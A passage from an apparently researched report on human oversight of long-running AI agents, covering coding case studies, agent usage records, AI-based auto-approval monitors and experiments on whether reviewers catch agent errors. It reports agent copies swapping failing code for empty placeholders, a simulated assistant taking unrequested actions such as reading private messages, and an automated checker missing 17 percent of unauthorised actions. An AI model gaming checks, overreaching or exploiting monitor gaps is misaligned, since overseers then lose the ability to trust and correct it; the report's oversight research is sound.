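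Before starting the full translation, Sumner spent about three hours working out the rules with Claude, then tested the process on three of the 1,448 files. He monitored the workflows and read their output on most of the 11 days. About two minutes into the full translation, copies of Claude began using commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work, so he changed the workflow to forbid them. Later, some copies replaced code that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders. He changed the instructions again, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

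In the terms used for other agents, Sumner was on the loop during the work and in the loop at the end. The new code replaced the old only after it had passed all of Bun's tests on every platform. Before merging it, he checked that the tests had really run and tried some commands himself.

Sumner mentions no rule that required the checks, and software development is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. He says he needed them to be confident enough to merge so much AI-written code responsibly. Cost was also a reason for them, whether or not he had it in mind. At standard prices the work cost about $165,000, or $15,000 a day, so an unnoticed mistake could waste thousands of dollars overnight.

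The rewrite added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one engineer would need about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, to read them, so a policy that a person must read every line would have defeated the purpose. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but he relied mainly on AI reviewers and on a test suite with more than a million checks. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, also credits the existing test suite with letting agents automate so much of the work.

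The checks weren't perfect, and the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. It also fixed 128 bugs in the old version. Merging the code didn't release it as a finished version, so Sumner's team had time to run more security reviews and find problems.

### GitHub and OpenAI

GitHub's rebuild of the software that runs its Copilot agent took much longer, about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), one engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. The AI laws described earlier don't require a person to supervise this kind of coding, but customers can give a company a reason to keep an approval step. Large customers often want their software suppliers to pass security audits, and auditors may look for a recorded approval of each change to a live system.

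OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes an even longer project, in which three of the company's engineers used Codex to build a software product of about a million lines in five months. They merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. Engineers could review the changes but didn't have to, and other agents did most of the reviewing. The project consisted of many separate tasks, so it isn't evidence of a single run lasting months.

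At an event about using Codex for large projects, OpenAI said the aim was to keep people "fully accountable for every line that ships". People can be accountable for code without reading it before it ships. In one demonstration, Codex rewrote a programming tool while a separate "watchdog" agent checked that the work still met the requirements.

These cases come from companies that make or sell coding agents, and companies rarely publish their failures. The cases also involve software, where automated tests can find many mistakes within minutes. Pan and colleagues found only one team that let an agent explore freely, and that agent worked on code in a sandbox with strict automated checks. A mistake by an agent that handles insurance claims may go undetected until the company loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed. A company that applied Sumner's policy to claims would have the same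 human supervision, but no comparable tests to catch mistakes while the supervisor slept.

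## Usage records: how long agents run before a person steps in

Usage records cover millions of ordinary requests, including small ones, while case reports cover a few projects that companies chose to publicise. The most detailed early study of usage records came from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, mostly does work that no AI law requires a person to approve.

### Anthropic's February study

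Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. One consists of Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as reading a file or sending a message) from its public API, which other companies use to build Anthropic's models into their own software. The API data cover more industries, but Anthropic can't reliably link the calls into sessions, so they don't show how long any run lasted. For privacy reasons, staff didn't read customers' records, so Anthropic's AI, Claude, judged what each action was for and whether a person was involved.

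The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic counts a turn as over when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic thinks the larger user base may have changed the mix of work.

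Anthropic argues that models could already handle more independence than people gave them, because the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Its internal figures are weaker evidence. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but better models could explain both changes. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that the company's Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this estimate measures human working time, not how long the agent runs.

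At the time, Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files, but users could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20 percent of them, and the share rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed, which would be human-on-the-loop rather than human-in-the-loop oversight. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder jobs that need more correction, and they may not be watching the turns they don't interrupt.

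On the API, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8 percent of actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes saw a person's message in the record and wrongly inferred that they were steering the agent. Having a human in the loop "in some way" is also a much looser test than requiring a person to approve an action before it takes effect. However, some customers may have staff who review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

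People were involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the jobs most likely to run for days may also be the least closely supervised.

### What later records add

The February figures cover a period that ended ten months ago. In later independent records, the typical turn is about the same length, but the longest turns are longer. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyses Claude Code records from companies that use Jellyfish to track their software teams. Zed's *Agent Metrics* (2026) covers many vendors' agents, which developers use through the Zed code editor.

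| Record | Period | Median turn | Longer turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | October 2025 to January 2026 | 45 seconds | One in 1,000 reached over 45 minutes by January |
| Jellyfish Research, Claude Code | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | One in 1,000 lasted over 94 minutes |
| Zed, ten agents | June 2026 | 37 to 80 seconds, depending on the agent | One in ten lasted over 4 to 11 minutes, depending on the agent |
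| Zed, ten most-used agents | Autumn 2026 | 34 seconds for the fastest agent | No figure |

The two studies cover different users, so the rise from 45 to 94 minutes isn't clear evidence of a trend. Jellyfish Research also found that long turns include a lot of waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, the 99.9th percentile for that model briefly passed 150 minutes and then settled near 90, perhaps because people tested the new model's limits before returning to ordinary work.

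In 83 percent of the longest turns, a person was active for no more than 30 percent of the time. Since the measure counts activity, it does not distinguish someone who silently watched the agent for an hour from someone who was away.

OpenAI's records show far more agent work, but they add up time across agents. Johnston and colleagues report that on 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. The top 1 percent recently reached about 71 hours in an average day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. Use outside the company was much lower, and about two thirds of users in other organisations never ran two agents at once during the week studied. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the growth by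 what the work would cost at API prices. None of these figures shows whether a single run lasted for days.

OpenAI also found that, over the previous six months, over half of successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) incorrectly reported those hours as the time agents took.

The clearest reports of runs longer than a day come from Cursor, which makes the coding tool of the same name. Cursor's *Share your experience with Long-running Agents* describes agents commonly running for hours or days, with examples of 25, 30 and 36 hours, the longest spent building a new chat platform. The agent proposes a plan, which the user can approve before the work starts, so approval doesn't interrupt the run. Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents* explains that several agents then check one another's work against the plan. However,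 Cursor was promoting a new product and gives no figure for how many runs last this long.

An agent can also be in use for months without working alone for long. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) analyses one researcher's agent over 306 days. The log contains 15,220 messages in the user's role, or about 50 a day, though some may have been automated. The agent averaged 2.3 tool results per message up to late May and 3.2 afterwards, so it was doing only a little more between messages.

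Usage records probably undercount long unsupervised runs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. A typical session had around four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average, occasionally over 100. But the study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues also leave out agents launched by batch scripts. A job that a company schedules to run unattended overnight could easily be missing from both.

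### An automated check in place of human approval

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced software that approves most of an agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the general method. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project without a check. Most other actions, such as running a command or contacting a website, go to a separate AI model, which checks whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and wait for a person.

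According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans from 14 August, unless users had chosen another setting. Users had been approving 97 percent of permission requests, and 25 percent of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skipped those requests. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Approval fatigue may explain part of the 97 percent, but most of the requests were probably harmless.

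People rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. This suggests that users may choose to keep some approval steps, especially at the start of a job, when changing direction is easy.

OpenAI's automated reviewer can greatly reduce how often a long run stops for a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without approval. Under the old default, each of the other 720 would have stopped the agent until a person responded. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped for a person after the other three.

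If an agent took one action a minute, those 10,000 actions would fill about a week. The agent would stop every 14 minutes under manual approval but only about once every two days with the automated reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues write that manual approval often made long background sessions impossible. In these cases, long runs were limited by approvals that no law required, and a product update removed most of those approvals.

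In a test of the first version of auto mode, the automated check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic calls auto mode an improvement for people who had been skipping approvals, but arguably a step backwards for those who reviewed every action carefully. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Companies can't replace human approval with an AI checker where the law requires a person to make the decision. A California insurer could use an AI checker to screen its agent's proposed denials of medical treatment, but a clinician would still have to make the decision. Auto mode therefore shows only how quickly human approvals can disappear when the law doesn't require them.

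Large organisations also got the new default later. In August auto mode was still optional on Enterprise plans to give administrators time to review it, and Anthropic hoped to make it the default within about a month. In October, when Anthropic extended auto mode to most Claude apps, it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before their default changed. Banks and hospitals are more likely than individual developers to be on these plans, but so are large software companies, and administrators may hesitate over security as much as regulation.

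### Why most coding turns are short

Half of Claude Code's turns ended within about 45 seconds. Law can't be the main reason they were that short, because none of the general AI laws requires a person to approve an agent's ordinary coding.

Some programmers work under stricter rules. A bank or medical device maker may need a recorded approval before new code goes live. But this approval normally comes after the agent has written and tested the code, so it wouldn't cause most turns to end within the first minute.

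The median is a poor measure of whether anything limits multi-day runs, though. If a law had banned every run longer than a day, the median turn would still have been about 45 seconds, because such runs are rare. The longest turns are a better test. In the spring, even in coding, only one interactive turn in a thousand lasted longer than about an hour and a half. Something other than law must therefore keep almost all of these turns short.

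The most obvious explanation is task size. Johnston and colleagues estimate that, even after rapid growth, only 25.6 percent of individual Codex users in May 2026 sent a request that would take an experienced person over eight hours. Users also tend to make their biggest request first and then ask for smaller changes, which adds short turns to the record.

Reliability matters more on bigger jobs, and agents still fail at a lot of difficult work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. When users interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason was to correct it or give it missing technical context (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

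Claude Code also stopped on its own, most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of these stops). Another 21 percent were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation. Even if law had caused every request for approval, it would explain only about one in nine of these stops. This upper limit is rough because Claude classified the reasons itself and the figures may not include the product's automatic permission prompts.

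More human input is sometimes associated with better results. In June, about a third of one-turn conversations with Cursor's cloud agents led to a proposed code change, compared with more than four in five conversations with at least 12 turns. The extra turns may not have caused the higher rate, because people probably keep talking to an agent when a job is going well and give up when it isn't.

Default settings probably had little to do with the 45-second median. Anthropic doesn't count a permission request as ending a turn, so time spent waiting for an answer may have made some turns look longer. The old default mattered more for long jobs, because a person had to stay nearby to keep approving actions. Trust seems to matter too, since people used auto-approval more as they gained experience, even though no rule had changed for them.

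Usage limits can interrupt a multi-day run even when the agents don't need anyone's approval. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents wrote five research papers, working 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before each first draft. They never asked for permission and received no research advice, but they had to be restarted 12 times after reaching their usage limits. One run lost 6.3 hours as a result.

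### Regulated fields and the missing firms

The coding evidence can't show how much law limits agents in banking or medicine. The law requires few approvals in coding, so other causes explain most of the stops there. A hospital could have the same problems with reliability and trust, plus a rule that only a doctor may prescribe.

Direct comparisons between fields are still crude. Among organisations that use OpenAI's products, Codex produced 26.8 percent of the average engineer's AI output in June and 1.9 percent of the average legal worker's. Lawyers' strict professional duties may explain some of that gap, but so may Codex's origin as a tool for programmers.

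OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams offer a better comparison, because they work in the same company as the engineers. In January they hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20 percent of their AI output, and within another month about 75 percent. The increase coincided with improved tools, training sessions and a company-wide effort to adopt Codex, so legal rules were probably not the main reason these teams hadn't used agents before. But the figures don't show that the teams allowed longer unsupervised runs, because a lawyer can use Codex all day and still approve everything it writes.

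Anthropic's API data show no simple link between regulation and autonomy. On a scale from 1 to 10, agents that retrieved patient records scored 3.2 for autonomy, while agents that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7. Regulation may not explain the difference, because retrieving a record needs little independence and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

The larger problem is selection, because a bank whose legal department refuses to allow agents never appears in Anthropic's or OpenAI's records. The firms that do appear may have unusually permissive lawyers or use agents only for work that the rules don't cover. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees as part of standardising how it develops software. This shows that a healthcare company can let an agent write code without approving each action, but not that it would let the agent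 make medical decisions.

A small share of agent activity in regulated fields could also have causes other than liability and oversight rules. Anthropic notes that an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may be harder to check than code, which could make people slower to trust it.

### How much agent work falls under sector rules

The industry shares give a rough idea of how much current agent work could be affected by sector rules. Software engineering made up nearly half of the API tool calls, and no other field had more than a few percent. About half of the activity was outside software, so The Decoder overstated the result when it said that agents barely exist there.

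Sector rules cover far less than half of the tool calls, since about half are in software and much of the rest is work such as sales or e-commerce. If finance, healthcare, insurance, law and recruitment each accounted for 4 percent of the calls, they would make up 20 percent together. Most of that would be reading, searching and drafting, which their rules usually let an agent do without approval.

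If the rules required human approval only for irreversible actions, and these were as common in regulated fields as elsewhere, a person would have to approve 0.16 percent of all tool calls, or about one in 600. The true figure could be several times higher, because some reversible decisions, such as approving a loan or refusing a treatment, may also need a person.

Even a small share of actions can interrupt a long run many times. An agent that takes one action a minute for three days takes 4,320 actions, and if 0.8 percent are irreversible, about 35 might need approval. If each approval took four hours and the agent could do nothing else while it waited, the job would take almost nine days instead of three. If the agent could save all 35 for one review at the end, it would wait only a few hours.

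These estimates also depend on Anthropic's choice to count tool calls. A coding agent may make hundreds of them to fix one fault, while an agent preparing an insurance claim may need ten. Counting each deployment once would probably give regulated fields a larger share. Sorting by industry also puts the work of a bank's programmers under software, even if banking rules apply to it.

Most importantly, the industry shares can understate how much the rules limit agents, because they cover only the work that companies allowed agents to do, which may be less than the companies wanted. Suppose regulated fields account for 20 out of every 100 tool calls, but the rules have prevented three quarters of the agent work those fields would otherwise do. Without the rules, those fields would make 80 calls, and the total would be 160. The rules would then have prevented 60 of 160 potential calls, or more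 than a third.

Records that included company settings could narrow this range. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has started to publish measures of how well it oversees its own agents. It could also report how often Enterprise administrators at banks, hospitals and software companies of similar size turn off auto mode. If administrators at banks turned it off much more often, regulation would be a likely reason, although security concerns could produce the same difference.

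## Experiments and field studies: whether human approval catches errors

Approval rules are based on the assumption that the person who signs off would notice a serious mistake. If reviewers usually miss such mistakes, a legislature might repeal the rule, a company might reduce approval to a click, or a regulator might demand slower and more careful review. These responses would have very different effects on long runs. The catch rate also determines whether a company would want sign-off even if no rule required it. The earlier examples used an assumed catch rate of 50%.

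### Wrong advice in medicine and the courts

Most experiments on automation bias mix wrong advice with right advice and count how often people follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false.

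| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly after a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions never misled the experienced group in the aneurysm study, but with so few readers, that could be luck. The mammogram suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but readers might be even less alert to them.

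Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a randomised trial summarised in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, ChatGPT's advice contained deliberate errors, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

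Explanations don't reliably help either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also finds that people defer more to software when its output is harder to check, which suggests that someone reviewing three days of an agent's work may defer to it too much.

Public decisions show a similar problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people judged defendants awaiting trial from case files, with or without a computer's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap.

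Doctors at work may be more independent than these results suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations. The doctors who had a chatbot's help evidently weren't copying it, because their notes were almost impossible to tell apart from other doctors' notes. But this comparison didn't involve planted errors, so it doesn't show that they would have caught any.

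### People checking AI agents

Approving an agent's work is harder than weighing a single piece of advice, because the approver has to judge work she didn't watch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent carry out six small tasks for each of 36 people with at least basic programming skills. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

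Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result, or 39 percent. The success rate rose with programming skill, from 17 percent for beginners to 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 57 percent for advanced programmers. It varied even more by type of defect, from 8 to 75 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

In 79 percent of the cases where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five, so adding "are you sure?" to an approval form would achieve little.

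Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Spending more time probably helps, but part of the gap must come from the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it.

People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, it is worrying for long runs, where a reviewer may see hundreds of correct actions between two mistakes.

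*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval of individual actions. In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 11 necessary actions and seven that went beyond the request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

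The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones and allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones, taking about eight seconds per decision. Their refusals depended heavily on the action. While 79 percent refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, only 12 percent refused an unrequested call to the airport. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might be glad to have the flight confirmed.

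Another group had an AI filter that allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the request. This cut the number of prompts by almost half, but people still blocked only 53.9 percent of the unrequested actions. Asking less often didn't make them more careful in these sessions, though the sessions included only about two minutes of decisions, which is probably too short for approval fatigue to set in.

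The last group could set rules in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two thirds of the time. Overall, they blocked just under 40 percent of unrequested actions. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes comparisons with the other groups less reliable. Still, the preference for "ask" is a problem for any company that hopes to replace approval gates with preset limits, because people may be reluctant to commit to those limits.

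### When the agent's account looks reasonable

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how the presentation of an agent's work affects how people check it. It reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

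In the next study, participants reviewed finished tasks. They recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked sensible.

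The researchers then combined the best features in a new display and compared it with the original. People correctly rejected wrong answers in 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the original. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 percent compared with 73. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the original. A company that measured only speed and user satisfaction would probably consider the new display a success.

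### What happens outside the laboratory

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented one.

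A well-known case of review in name only comes from health insurance, where many US states require a doctor to review refusals made on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records showing that doctors at Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx flagged tests that didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and according to former employees, doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

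Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a longer reply, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx only matches codes and is neither AI nor an algorithm. It said it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. It also said that most of these claims are paid automatically and that the rejections are less than 1 percent of all its claims. These points suggest that the system's potential harm is limited, but they don't explain how a doctor could examine a file in 1.2 seconds.

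The speed doesn't prove that the rejections were wrong. If the list of acceptable diagnoses is good, reading the file may rarely change the decision. But it did for a Maryland physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal, so most such mistakes would go undiscovered. The Hospitalist reports that two members of Cigna health plans sued in California, arguing that the company had broken its duty to review claims thoroughly and fairly.

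### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. He thinks the policies therefore do harm as well as failing to help, because a reviewer's presence makes a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when it fails.

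Green would move the main check earlier. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the case before the agency goes ahead. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, raises a similar doubt about new American rules for AI in government. Some financial regulators also question whether a human in the loop is the right safeguard.

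The argument is most convincing when an agency would not have used the algorithm without a reviewer. If it would have used the algorithm anyway, a reviewer who catches 40 percent of the errors is better than none. Green's paper also includes evidence that reviewers can do much more than approve whatever an algorithm recommends. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child abuse overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's mistakes. They had heard the caller's allegation themselves, so they could compare the score with it.

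Under Green's proposal, an agent could face a long delay before its first run but no interruption afterwards. An agency that couldn't show its oversight worked might not be able to use the agent at all.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Green and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues think today's agents make this worse because they produce long records faster than anyone can read them, and because their prompts suit the software's workflow better than the user's need to understand what is happening.

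The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, tired users will reward whatever is easiest to approve. The agents may then learn to write confident summaries that discourage closer reading. The paper predicts this but doesn't show that it has happened.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents in the way they learned not to trust every search result. They argue that a search engine only gives people something to read, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change, or that better explanations will solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results support them on explanations, since a clearer display mostly made people faster and more confident.

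The evidence for lasting skill loss is thinner. Much of it concerns people who used AI to write essays or help with other work, not people who supervised agents for months. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of agents were no worse at resolving defects than other participants. But programming skill affected performance so strongly that any real loss of skill would probably lower the catch rate.

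### Making approval work better

The simplest proposal is to ask for human approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day may be safer than one that sends 500. Its results come from a model, not from human reviewers, and Yan's experiment shows that fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better decisions.

The timing of checks also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculates when to stop an agent for a check, using the chance of error at each step and the time needed to check the work, find a mistake and redo the work. The researchers tested the method with 48 people and a simulated agent that did shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with one check at the end, the calculated stops cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds. They reduced the time by about 29 percent when the error came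 early, because users could catch it before the agent had built much on it, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. Most participants (81 percent) preferred the intermediate checks.

So a well-placed approval gate can shorten a job. But the study set the agent's error rate at 7 to 12.5 percent per step, and a person was always available to answer. If the agent rarely makes mistakes, or the reviewer is asleep when it stops for approval, the gate could easily make the job take longer.

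Reviewers also do better when they have information of their own, as the Allegheny screeners did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an identification task and found automation bias in 9.0 percent of cases among the general public and 3.9 percent among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. These rates are far lower than in the mammogram study, although the task was different and no group saw the AI's answer first for comparison. A finance manager can't redo a three-day reconciliation, but she could write down what she expects to owe each major supplier before she opens the agent's report.

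Rejecting an action should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer AI errors when each correction took extra effort. On many approval screens, approving takes one click, but refusing means explaining what to do instead.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies give reviewers regular breaks, rotate them between tasks and have them practise without AI. The person who approves the work also shouldn't gain from approving it. Companies can plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control that may fail and needs its own tests. Feedback may also help. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study resolved 28 percent of hidden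 defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51 percent in the second, though practice could account for some of that improvement.

### Why better review would limit long runs more

None of these experiments tested a person who signs off on several days of an agent's work. Most lasted an hour or less and had people judge single images, small pieces of code or short web tasks. Errors were also much more common than they would be with a good agent. A real approver may know the business well and have her job at stake, which should make her more careful, but she may also have given hundreds of approvals that month. The experiments can't show which of these differences matters more, so a 39 or 60 percent catch rate may not hold for a multi-day run.

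If a run produces 100 actions for approval and a manager spends eight seconds on each, as Yan's participants did, she finishes in about 13 minutes. At ten minutes each, she needs nearly 17 hours, or more than two working days. Either way, the agent may have to wait for her to arrive in the morning. A company can cheaply pay someone to click "approve" at night, but finding a qualified person to study each action then is difficult and expensive.

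Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 rejections, at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, the rejections would have taken 25,000 hours, or full-time work for about 70 doctors over those two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

Rules that let people approve actions with a quick click therefore do little to limit long runs or catch errors. If regulators respond to the evidence by requiring real review of every action that needs approval, many long runs could become uneconomic. Companies would then have a strong reason to reduce the number of these actions, and regulators could allow this if the remaining reviews caught more of the serious mistakes.

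## Precedents: regulated work that runs without approval of each action

When reviewers miss errors, regulators can do things other than make review stricter. In stock trading, eye screening and driving, they have let machines act without a person approving each action, and have relied on other safeguards. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. Aviation regulators, by contrast, still require two pilots in airliners that can land themselves. These cases give some idea of whether regulators keep approval rules once machines are good enough.

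### Algorithmic trading

Every stock order once passed through a person, who called it out on an exchange floor or typed it into a terminal. Thomas Peterffy, a pioneer of electronic trading, recalls that Nasdaq objected in 1987 when he wired a computer into its terminal, because its rules required people to enter orders on the keyboard. He then built a machine to press the keys. Exchanges later accepted orders directly from computers, more because this was faster and cheaper than because anyone had proved the algorithms safe.

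The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in 2010. It requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls that address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders above pre-set credit and capital limits, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. If the capital limit is $50 million, the broker's software should reject an order that would exceed it, but nobody has to approve the orders below it.

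The limits failed in 2012 at Knight Capital, a large US brokerage, which lost more than $460 million. Knight had made a mistake in late July while installing new code in its order router, and this set off an old, defective function. When the market opened on 1 August, the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the SEC. By the time the router stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, Courthouse News reports.

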